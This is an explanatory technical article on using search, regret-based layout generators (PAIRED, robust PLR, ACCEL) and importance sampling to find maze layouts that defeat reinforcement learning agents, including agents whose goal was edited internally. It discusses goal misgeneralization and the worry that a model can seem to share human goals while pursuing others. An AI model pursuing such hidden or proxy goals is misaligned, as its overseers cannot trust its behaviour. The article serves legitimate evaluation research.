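# Searching for obstacle layouts that defeat an agent whose goal has been edited

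## Maze agents, edits to their targets, and ways of choosing test mazes

Searching for obstacle layouts that defeat an edited agent is a proposed way to test whether an edit inside a maze-solving neural network has changed what the network heads for. While the network is running, a researcher can overwrite some of the numbers passing through it to send it to a chosen square instead of the prize it was rewarded for reaching in training. Most tests of these edits have used random mazes. Under the proposal, a computer program would instead search for mazes where the edited network fails, and researchers would then work out what can be learned from the failures.

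Mazes are a convenient toy setting because anyone can see where the agent went and where it should have gone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe the larger worry behind the work, that a model can appear to share human goals and still competently pursue other ones in use, so watching its behaviour can mislead.

### The agent and its mazes

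An agent here is a program that acts in an environment. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this rule. The network that Mini and colleagues studied takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese, and gives a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. One attempt at a maze is an episode. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the episode ends and the agent collects a reward of 10.

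The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted for delay. A reward that arrives after *k* steps is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Short routes therefore earn slightly more than long ones. All the agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over many episodes to increase its expected return.

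A layout, which most papers call a "level", is one complete maze: the walls, the starting square and the positions of any objects. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat the layout as a free parameter of an otherwise fixed environment and define the goal separately, as a reward function. This allows an experimenter to score the same walk through a maze under two different goals.

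A program generates the training layouts. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, each with a practically endless supply of layouts. They recommend training an agent on 500 layouts and then averaging its score over new ones, since an agent that sees only a few layouts can do well by memorising sequences of moves. Procgen's maze game uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every wall in place and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall that separates two areas that are already connected. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares.

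Here are two mazes that this procedure could produce on a very small grid. S is the start, C is the cheese, # is a wall, and T is the target, an empty square that the experimenter has picked.

```
straight maze        detour maze

.  .  .  #  .        .  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .        .  #  .  #  .
.  #  C  #  .        .  #  C  #  .
.  #  #  #  .        .  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  .  T        S  .  .  #  T
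```

The straight maze and the detour maze differ only in the position of one block of wall, which is at the top of the fourth column in the straight maze and at the bottom in the detour maze. The cheese is eight steps from the start in both. The target is four steps away in the straight maze and twelve in the detour maze, where the only route goes up the left side, across the top and down the right.

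### What an edit to the target changes

When the network processes a picture of the maze, each layer computes a set of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses as input. An experimenter can replace some of these activations partway through and let the rest of the computation run as usual, or can change the network's permanent weights. Retargeting means using either kind of change to make the agent head for a new place, without further training. Mini and colleagues retargeted their mouse by changing as little as one activation.

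*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a related but more ambitious idea, with the slogan *Just retarget the search*. It suggests finding the process inside an AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal, finding the system's internal representation of what its designers want it to pursue, and making that representation the search's target. This plan presupposes that such a search process exists. If a maze network had one, and the edit set its target to the square T, the mouse should reach T by whatever route the walls allow.

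Suppose that in the straight maze the unedited mouse goes up the left side and round to the cheese, while the edited mouse turns right and walks four squares to T. The edit may have replaced the goal, so that the network now finds its way to T as it used to find its way to the cheese. Or it may only have added a bias towards any step that reduces the mouse's straight-line distance to T. The mouse would take the same four steps in either case, so even repeated runs of the straight maze cannot show which explanation is right.

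The detour maze can distinguish a mouse whose goal has been replaced from one that is merely pulled towards T. The mouse with the replaced goal first moves up, away from T, and reaches it after twelve steps. The mouse that is merely pulled walks two squares to the right and stops at the wall, two squares short of T, because its only open step leads back, further from T. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) describes an earlier test maze with this trap, in which an agent heading straight for the exit runs into an obstacle and has to retreat first.

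An edit might also leave the goal "get to the cheese" unchanged and alter only where the network registers the cheese. The mouse would then walk to T as skilfully, detours included, as if T itself had become the goal, so changing the walls probably cannot distinguish the two cases. In this setting, "the goal changed" can therefore only describe behaviour, meaning that the agent now uses its ability to find its way to reach a different destination.

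An agent can navigate well but head for the wrong destination even if nobody has edited its goal, and the standard terms come from such cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. If every training maze has its cheese in the top-right corner, going to the corner earns as much reward as going to the cheese, so training doesn't favor either goal. The corner is then a proxy goal, and an agent that has learned it may miss the cheese when the cheese is somewhere else. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or wanders about without doing anything sensible.

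Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if a goal-directed agent had produced it, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it would be if a "device" had. A device is a policy that optimises nothing in particular. They count behaviour as goal misgeneralization when the reward is low and the path looks more like an agent's than a device's. They concede that the test is hard to compute outside small worlds, and that more than one goal may fit the same behaviour. The second difficulty also applies to edited agents, as in the straight maze.

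### Regret

To compare failures across mazes one needs a score that allows for how hard each maze is. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use regret, the gap between the payoff a decision brought and the best payoff available in the same setting. For an agent with policy π on layout θ, Abdel Sadek and colleagues write it as

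Gᴿ(π; θ) = max Vᴿ(π′; θ) − Vᴿ(π; θ),

where Vᴿ is the expected return under the goal R and the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. (Murphy uses the same word for a total that mounts up while an agent is still learning. Here it belongs to one agent on one layout.)

Take the mouse that is under a mere pull, pay a reward of 1 for reaching T, and set γ to 0.99:

- Straight maze: best return 0.96, mouse's return 0.96, regret 0.
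- Detour maze: best return 0.89, mouse's return 0, regret 0.89.

Suppose someone also blocks the top of the fourth column in the detour maze. No agent can then reach T, so the best return falls to 0 and the regret is 0 too, although the mouse still fails. Regret leaves out failures that no agent could have avoided, which is its main advantage for guiding a search.

Regret also depends on the goal in the superscript. A mouse that walks straight to the cheese in the detour maze has no regret under the goal "reach the cheese" and a regret of 0.89 under the goal "reach T". Any measurement of an edited agent's regret therefore has to specify which goal is used, and a test of the edit should use "reach T", where T is the target square.

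In a small maze, an ordinary shortest-path program can find the best return. In larger or messier environments, researchers usually substitute the return of a reference agent, a second agent whose success shows that the layout has a solution. The accuracy of the measured regret then depends on how close the reference agent comes to the best return.

### Three sources of test mazes

Test mazes usually come from a random generator. The experimenter generates mazes that were not used to train the agent or tune the edit, runs the agent on each, and reports how often it fails. This is still common practice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, describes tests on grids of five sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and a shortest-path program to find the ideal route.

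How much such a test can reveal depends on the maze generator. The small grid drawn above allows 192 loop-free mazes, and the bottom row is open from S to T in 95 of them. If a generator drew all 192 equally often, a mouse that was only pulled toward T would reach it in just under half of them. With the cheese out of the way, a mouse whose goal had really become T would reach it in every maze. A few dozen random mazes would easily distinguish the two mice, so there is no need to search for test mazes in a case this crude.

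That result has two weaknesses. First, some generators rarely produce the structure that matters. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) explains that scattering blocks at random could build the walls of a simple four-room house but is unlikely to, and an agent trained on scattered blocks may never learn to walk round a wall. Second, an edited agent's failures may be rare and specific. It might manage short detours and fail only on some unusual combination of a long detour and nearby cheese. If it fails on one maze in a thousand, a test on 100 random mazes has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures.

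Hand-made mazes address the problem of structure, because the designer builds each one for a known purpose. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) includes among its test mazes a spiral labyrinth, a grid of up to sixteen rooms, and a branching maze that forces the agent to back out of dead ends. The detour maze is also hand-made. But a hand-made set includes only layouts the designer thought of, and nobody knows in advance which layouts will cause trouble for an edited network.

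Search uses an optimiser to choose the test mazes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes the basic method. An adversary picks a starting condition, runs the agent, and checks whether it fails, using everything observed so far to pick the next condition and stopping at the first failure. A naive adversary draws conditions at random, and a better one is judged by how many episodes, or how much time, it saves by comparison. For mazes, the starting condition is the layout. An adversary that simply minimises the agent's return can easily succeed by walling off the target. Layout generators such as PAIRED and ACCEL, which were made for training agents, seek layouts with high regret instead.

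Unlike testing on random mazes, searching for mazes that defeat the agent does not estimate how often it fails. A Stanford AI Lab overview of safety testing for autonomous systems distinguishes finding any failure, called falsification, from estimating the probability of failure, and the two call for different methods. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or most severe, and miss others. A search may therefore return ten layouts that all defeat the agent in the same way.

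To judge from a failure found by search whether the goal changed, we need to know where the edited mouse ended up and whether the unedited mouse fails in the same maze. Suppose an edited mouse reaches T in 95 of 100 random mazes, and a search then finds the detour maze, where it fails. If it stops against the wall two squares from T, the edit looks like a pull toward T. If it goes to the cheese, the old goal still affects its behaviour and prevailed in this layout. If the unedited mouse also gets lost in the detour maze when someone puts real cheese at T, the failure is one of navigation and is evidence of almost nothing about the edit. Neither the 95 per cent success rate nor the fact that the search found a failure is enough to decide between these explanations. If a search finds no failure, the Stanford AI Lab overview lists as unsolved the question of how sure anyone can then be that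 the system is safe.

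## 2018–2019: searching for mazes that defeat a trained agent

The searches of 2018 and 2019 tested unedited agents. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford used optimisers to find out whether agents with high average scores still failed reliably on some layouts.

### Simple mazes that defeat a capable agent

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that look for a goal in a 3D maze. Unlike the cheese-seeking mouse, which gets a picture of the whole maze, these agents have only a first-person view, so they have to explore and remember where they have been. *DeepMind Lab* (2016) describes a task of this type, in which a program builds a new maze for every three-minute episode. The best strategy is to learn the layout quickly and then return to the goal as often as possible. By 2018 agents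 had reached human level on average in first-person mazes, and Ruderman and colleagues asked whether biases in the usual distribution of mazes were hiding weaknesses.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe two ways their group at DeepMind searched for failures. One, apparently the method behind the maze results, uses derivative-free optimisation to adjust the environment and minimise the agent's expected reward. The optimiser proposes layouts, runs the agent on them, and uses the scores to decide what to propose next. It does not need a formula for how moving a wall would change the score. This suits mazes, because a block of wall is either there or not, so there is no gradient to follow.

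The search found surprisingly simple mazes on which the agents failed to find the goal. Kohli and colleagues plot an agent's probability of failure on each of many mazes. The probability is low for most mazes but close to 1 for a small fraction, which random sampling almost never produces. The agent still failed on these mazes after many of their walls were removed.

Removing walls makes the result much more convincing. An optimiser that only minimises reward may return a maze that is impossible to solve, or so tangled that a person would get lost in it too. Both are unlikely when few walls remain. The simplified mazes serve roughly the same purpose as the reference agent in regret, because they make it clear that a competent agent would have succeeded. The drawback is that the usual generator may never produce such sparse mazes, so the agent may be failing because the maze is unlike those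 it trained on. That is still a failure to generalise, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

The failures also transferred. Ruderman and colleagues found that mazes that defeat one agent tend to defeat others, even agents with significantly different network architectures. If the failures came from the quirks of one network, there should be little transfer. A likelier cause is something the agents had in common, and similar training mazes are the obvious candidate. (For an edited agent this is a complication, since a maze that defeats it may defeat the unedited agent as well.)

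An agent that cannot find the goal in a simple maze most likely has a capability failure, and nothing in these results suggests that the agents were pursuing the wrong goal. People in the field seem to have read the work that way. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) lists Ruderman's talk under robustness, and puts talks on value alignment and hidden incentives under a separate heading, specification. Researchers did not use layouts found by search to study an agent's goal until later.

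### Bad layouts and bad agents

Richard Everett, the second author of the maze study, also led a similar project at Oxford. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) searched for bad layouts in two other games. In one, a single agent drives round a track, and the optimiser chooses its shape. In the other, four agents compete to harvest resources on a grid, and the optimiser places the resources and walls.

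They did not move walls or bends one at a time. They first trained a generative network on layouts from a handwritten generator, so that it could compress a layout into a short list of numbers and turn such a list back into a layout. The optimiser then searched over the lists. According to the longer version of *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each game had 10,000 training layouts, each list had ten numbers, and the agents played every candidate layout eight times. The main optimiser was an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which tries a batch of 21 candidates, keeps the best and varies them to make the next batch. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate, needed a fifth as many samples but found fewer of the very worst tracks. (The longer version also cites an earlier maze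 designer, an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2018 to build mazes for other programs to solve.)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the racing agent averaged 0.87 over 1,000 random tracks. The search found a track full of sharp corners where the agent scored 0.13. In the harvesting game, the agent averaged 0.61 and scored 0.05 on the worst layout.

The two drops probably have different causes. Resources in the harvesting game grow back faster when there are others nearby, and the optimiser had spread them out, which removed this bonus. Even perfect players would have collected less, so the layout explains some of the fall to 0.05. On the racing track, a more careful driver could probably have done much better. Everett and colleagues trained new agents on tracks where crashes were likely, and the crash rate on random tracks fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The new agents drove more slowly, which reduced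 their reward by 5 per cent. Searching for low reward does not distinguish a bad layout from a bad driver, but searching for high regret does.

### What random testing costs

Neither project estimated how often an agent would encounter a layout as bad as those its search found. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, treats finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks, and begins with how much testing each requires when the tester draws starting conditions at random.

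Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in a random episode. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After 1/*p* episodes that chance is still 37 per cent, and it takes about 3/*p* episodes to bring it down to 5 per cent. A tester who wants reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below some small number ε therefore needs at least 1/ε episodes, and about 3/ε failure-free ones for the usual 95 per cent. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/*p* episodes at more than 50 per cent. By the paper's own formula it is 13.5 per cent.)

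Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles.

Their two experiments were on a smaller scale. One used a simulated racing car, with the shape of the track as the starting condition and any collision with a wall as a failure. The other used a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, with its initial pose as the starting condition and a fall as a failure. One typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

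### Learning where to look from weaker agents

The remedy is a failure predictor, a network *f* that takes a starting condition *x* and estimates the probability that the agent will fail from there. Scoring a condition with *f* takes very little computation compared with running the agent, so a tester can score thousands of conditions and run the agent on only a few.

Uesato and colleagues trained *f* on records from the agent's training, because the finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples. A set of random episodes as large as the humanoid's whole training run would contain only two or three falls. Each outcome is also recorded as either a failure or not, so an optimiser has no signal that it is getting close to a failure. Earlier versions of the agent failed far more often, and some training methods add further failures by making the agent's actions partly random so that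 it explores. For each training episode, the records gave the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of added randomness where there was any, and whether the agent failed. Uesato and colleagues discarded the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and trained *f* on the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

To find a failure, the program draws a batch of random starting conditions (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), scores them all with *f*, and runs the agent on the one with the highest score. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new batch and tries again. Drawing fresh batches keeps the search from getting stuck on a condition that *f* wrongly rates as dangerous. If *f* were a perfect predictor, it would be quicker to find the single worst condition and run the agent on it repeatedly.

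The table gives the number of episodes each task needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
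| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median reduction in the number of episodes needed to find a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where the expected time to find a failure fell from about three days to a little over an hour.

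Uesato and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which did fairly well. They reran the trained humanoid from the starting poses that had made it fall during training, most recent first. Finding a fall this way took a median of about 10,000 episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five agents didn't fall from any of the old poses, although it could still fall from others, which shows that an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it met in training and keep the underlying weakness.

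The predictor also assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to those of the final agent. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is the product of two numbers, one for how hard the starting condition is and one for how weak the agent is. Training then lowers the second number without changing the ranking of conditions. The predictor can learn that ranking from the weak agents, which fail often, even if it misjudges how often the strong agent fails. Uesato and colleagues say that the probability does not factor exactly this way in practice, and that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The method worked in both of their domains, but in both the weaker agents were earlier versions of the agent under test. If someone edits an agent after training, its earlier versions provide no record of the failures that the edit causes.

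### From a biased sample to a failure rate

A tester who deliberately picks hard cases will see far more failures than the agent would have in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Write *g*(*x*) for the probability that the ordinary generator produces condition *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the tester's procedure picks it. The estimate of the failure rate from *n* episodes is

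P̂ = (1/*n*) Σ [*g*(*Xₜ*) / *q*(*Xₜ*)] · *Cₜ*,

where *Xₜ* is the starting condition of episode *t*, and *Cₜ* is 1 if the agent failed in that episode and 0 if it did not. If the tester picks some condition ten times as often as the generator would, each failure there counts for a tenth.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero, however small, for every condition that the generator can produce and on which the agent can fail.

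Uesato and colleagues choose the cases by rejection sampling. The program draws conditions from the ordinary generator, accepts each with probability √*f*(*x*), and runs the agent only on those it accepts. The researchers prove that the square root gives the estimate with the lowest variance when *f* is exactly right. The program weights each failure by *Z*/√*f*(*x*), where *Z* is the average of √*f* over ordinary conditions, and it can compute *Z* without running the agent.

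Suppose one random maze in 100 has a long detour, and the agent fails on half of those and never on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so 300 random mazes would give one or two failures. Suppose also that the predictor gives detour mazes a failure probability of 0.25 and all others 0.0001. The program then accepts detour mazes half the time and other mazes 1 per cent of the time, so about a third of the mazes it runs have detours, and the agent fails about 50 times in 300 episodes. *Z* is 0.0149 and each failure has a weight of 0.0298, so the estimate is still 0.5 per cent, although the predictor was wrong about both kinds of maze. If the predictor had given detour mazes a probability of exactly zero, the program would never have run one, and its estimate would have been zero.

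The damage is subtler when the predictor's estimate for some kind of failure is far too low but not zero. The overall estimate is still right on average, but most test runs miss these failures and come out too low, while a few hit them and give them enormous weights. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure, and they suggest also running ordinary random tests and using those results whenever they contain several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

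This need to cover every kind of failure makes the savings in the lower half of the table much smaller, at 14 times for driving and 34 times for the humanoid. A search for a single failure can return to the same weak spot every time.

Knowing the failure rate also lets a tester compare agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training and tried to pick the most reliable. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of them, because none of the 36 failed during the test. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing. The last version in training was not the safest, so they could not have found the safest by simply taking the most trained agent.

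The optimised mazes of Ruderman and colleagues cannot be weighted in the same way without more information. An optimiser that keeps altering a maze until the agent fails gives no simple value for *q*(*x*), and removing half the walls may make *g*(*x*) zero. Such a maze proves that a failure exists, and it is worth studying if the agent keeps failing there, but it should not be counted in a failure rate.

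Later work on estimating failure rates includes the 2024 paper on state-dependent importance sampling. Most later research on maze agents instead used optimised layouts to train better agents, as Everett and colleagues had done once with their racing tracks. From 2020, researchers trained the generator and the agent together, and trained the generator to produce layouts with high regret instead of low reward.

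## 2020–2022: layout generators that seek regret, from PAIRED to ACCEL

When a generator and an agent train together, the generator proposes layouts on which the agent does badly, the agent improves by training on them, and the generator then has to find new ones. Dennis and colleagues named this problem unsupervised environment design. Researchers built these generators to produce better agents, so nearly all their published results measure an agent after training. Testing an agent depends instead on which layouts the generator searches for and how well it finds them.

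### Why low reward is the wrong target

A generator that is rewarded whenever the agent fails can wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues built such a generator, a minimax adversary, to compare with their own method. Agents trained against it never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random layouts, and using several adversaries and several agents at once made little difference. Minimax training also failed with a simulated one-legged hopper, where the adversary pushed on the joints. For 300 rounds of training, the researchers limited how hard it could push. Once the limit was gone, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

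One remedy is to discard layouts that look too hard or too easy. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites POET, an earlier system that evolved terrain for a two-legged walker and kept only terrain where the walker's return fell between 50 and 300. Someone has to choose that range by hand for every new game.

Regret does not require such a range. Dennis and colleagues take the idea from decision theory, where minimising worst-case regret is one of several rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose policy A scores 0 in both of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximising the worst score leads to A, because 0 is better than −1. Minimising the worst regret leads to B, because B's worst regret is 1 and A's is 100.

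Averaging can also mislead. In a hypothetical set of five environments, a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each policy. Each of these five averages 80, higher than the steady policy's 75, despite failing in one environment. The steady policy's worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

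### PAIRED: a second agent shows that the maze can be solved

Dennis and colleagues called their method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent they want to train. The antagonist is a second agent of the same design, and the adversary is the network that builds the mazes. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary starts from an empty 15-by-15 grid with a wall round the edge, which leaves 169 free cells. It picks a cell for the agent's start, then one for the goal, and then makes 50 choices of where to put a block of wall. Choosing an occupied cell has no effect, so it can build mazes with fewer blocks.
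2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished maze several times. They see only a small patch of the grid around them.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. High regret counts as reward for the adversary and the antagonist, and low regret counts as reward for the protagonist.

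(In some runs both agents trained on the ordinary maze reward, and only the adversary trained on regret. Those agents learned to solve more complex mazes, perhaps because regret is a noisy signal that depends partly on an opponent the agent cannot see.)

Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9·*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of steps taken and *T* is the most allowed. With a limit of 250 steps, the adversary's reward works out as follows:

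- Nobody can reach the goal: 0 − 0 = 0.
- Both agents always reach it in 10 steps: 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.
- The antagonist reaches it in 150 steps and the protagonist never does: 0.46 − 0 = 0.46.
- The antagonist reaches it in 10 steps and the protagonist never does: 0.96 − 0 = 0.96.

The adversary now gets no reward for walling off the goal. Its reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist has learned to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to be rewarded. A tester would also want to find failures in easy mazes first, because those failures can't be blamed on the maze. The sparse mazes of Ruderman and colleagues were convincing for the same reason.

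The estimate in step 3 tends to be too low. In a maze with no chance events, the antagonist's return can easily fall below the best possible return but cannot exceed it. Therefore, apart from noise in the protagonist's average, a high score is good evidence of a failure that another agent could have avoided. A score of zero is much weaker evidence that there was no such failure, because the antagonist may have got lost too.

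Scoring every impossible maze as zero can make it hard for the adversary to learn. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through the grid cell by cell, placing the start, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Agents in that version learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this type builds mostly impossible mazes, which all score zero, so it gets no signal about which changes would help.

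### How good PAIRED's mazes were

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts per agent and five training runs per method. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal in the two hardest mazes, a spiral labyrinth and a branching maze.

| Training layouts | Labyrinth | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
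| Random | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with random training overstates PAIRED's advantage. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the random generator could place up to 25 wall blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50. When both had 50, random training did better than PAIRED, and its agent solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps. Random training also did better when both had 25, with an average return over eight test mazes of 0.4 after 250 million steps, against 0.2 for PAIRED. Comparing PAIRED with the minimax adversary is fairer because both built their mazes in the same way. That comparison supports regret over low reward as a target, but it doesn't show that PAIRED finds better mazes than random generation does.

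In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attribute PAIRED's problems to the difficulty of training its adversary. The adversary makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, while both agents keep changing. In mazes, it tended to settle early on a narrow range of designs.

PAIRED failed in a different way in a car-racing game. The adversary placed 12 points to define a track, and the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. Easy tracks still earned the adversary a reward if only the antagonist could drive them, so the tracks became simpler over time. After five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track. Mediratta and colleagues got much better results by rewarding the networks for varied choices and by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With changes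 of this kind, PAIRED roughly matched ACCEL in mazes and beat robust PLR at racing.

The collapse onto a few designs would harm testing as well as training, because an adversary stuck on one type of maze may never try the type that defeats the agent.

### Robust PLR: draw at random and keep the worst

Some of the same researchers then tried Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which doesn't train a network to build mazes. It draws layouts at random and stores the ones where the agent seems to have the most to gain. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* introduces a version called robust PLR, which chooses randomly between two options before each episode.

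On heads, the program draws a new random layout, runs the agent on it without training, and scores the layout by estimated regret. The layout goes into a store that holds 4,000. Once the store is full, a new layout gets in only if it outscores the stored layout least likely to be replayed, which it then replaces. On tails, the program picks a layout from the store, trains the agent on it and updates its score. A layout's chance of being picked depends 70% on how its score ranks and 30% on how long ago the agent last played it. The time since last play counts because scores go out of date as the agent learns.

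The original PLR also trained on the new random layouts. Robust PLR leaves them out, which halves the training per episode played but produced better agents. With equal numbers of training updates, average returns on the eight test mazes were 0.7 for robust PLR and 0.5 for the original, both well ahead of PAIRED. The robust PLR agents also learned a recognisable strategy, which was roughly to follow the right-hand wall.

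Surprisingly, random drawing beat a trained adversary. The researchers suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a maze, in which case random draws would hit the important combinations fairly soon. They also admit that the method depends entirely on what the random generator produces and may fail in larger spaces.

When the agent being tested no longer learns, robust PLR does little more than generate random layouts and save the worst ones for closer study. It finds them no faster than random testing would.

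### Two ways to estimate regret without a second agent

Robust PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist. Both estimate regret using the agent's value function, *V*(*s*), which predicts the return the agent will collect from position *s* onward. Agents trained by the usual methods learn this function anyway.

Positive value loss measures how often and by how much things go better than predicted:

PVL = (1/*T*) Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)^(*k*−*t*) · δₖ , 0 ), where *k* runs from *t* to *T*.

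Here *T* is the episode length, and the prediction error δₖ is the reward at step *k*, plus γ times the prediction for the next position, minus the prediction for the current one. The discount factor γ is as before, and λ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of errors further ahead. The inner sum estimates the advantage, which is how much better the episode went from step *t* on than the agent had predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) therefore describes the score as an average advantage with negative values set to zero.

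Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the best return the agent has ever had on that layout, *R*max:

MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σₜ [ *R*max − *V*(*sₜ*) ].

Suppose an agent reaches the goal on one attempt in five, earning the best possible return of 0.9 when it does. Its average return is 0.18, so its regret is 0.72. Suppose also that it correctly predicts 0.18 from every position, and that γ and λ are 1 for simplicity. Once the agent has succeeded at least once, maximum Monte Carlo gives 0.72, the correct regret. Positive value loss gives 0.72 on a successful attempt and 0 on a failed one, an average of 0.14.

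If the agent never reaches the goal and correctly predicts a return of 0, both estimates are 0, even though its regret is 0.9. Maximum Monte Carlo depends on the agent's best attempt being close to the best possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that this requires enough attempts. More attempts will not help if the agent cannot solve the maze at all.

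So neither score can distinguish a solvable maze on which the agent always fails from one where the goal is walled off. This does little harm in training, since the agent would learn almost nothing from either maze. For a tester it is a serious defect, because a solvable maze that reliably defeats the agent is exactly what the search is for. (From 2024 researchers raised broader doubts about both scores.)

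### ACCEL: change the layouts that worked

Robust PLR forgets everything it has learned about what makes a layout hard each time it draws a new one. ACCEL, by Parker-Holder and colleagues, makes new layouts by changing old ones. The name stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, and the "editing" is of mazes: nobody edits the network. The loop is:

1. Put some starting layouts in the store. For mazes these can be empty rooms.
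2. About one time in ten, generate a fresh layout, run the agent on it without training, and store it if its estimated regret is high enough.
3. The rest of the time, pick stored layouts as robust PLR does, and train the agent on them.
4. From the layouts just played, take the few that the agent now finds easiest, meaning those with the highest return minus estimated regret. Make a handful of random changes to each.
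5. Run the agent on the changed layouts without training, and store those whose estimated regret is high enough.
6. Go back to step 2.

In the maze experiments, the regret estimate was positive value loss. Each round of changes had five steps, and each step could add a wall, remove one or move the goal.

Here is how a layout might develop over two rounds of changes. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

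```
empty room         first mutation     second mutation

.  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .      .  .  #  .  .
S  .  .  .  G      S  .  #  .  G      S  .  #  .  G
.  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .      .  .  #  .  .
.  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .
```

The shortest routes take 4, 6 and 8 steps. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, the best returns are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92.

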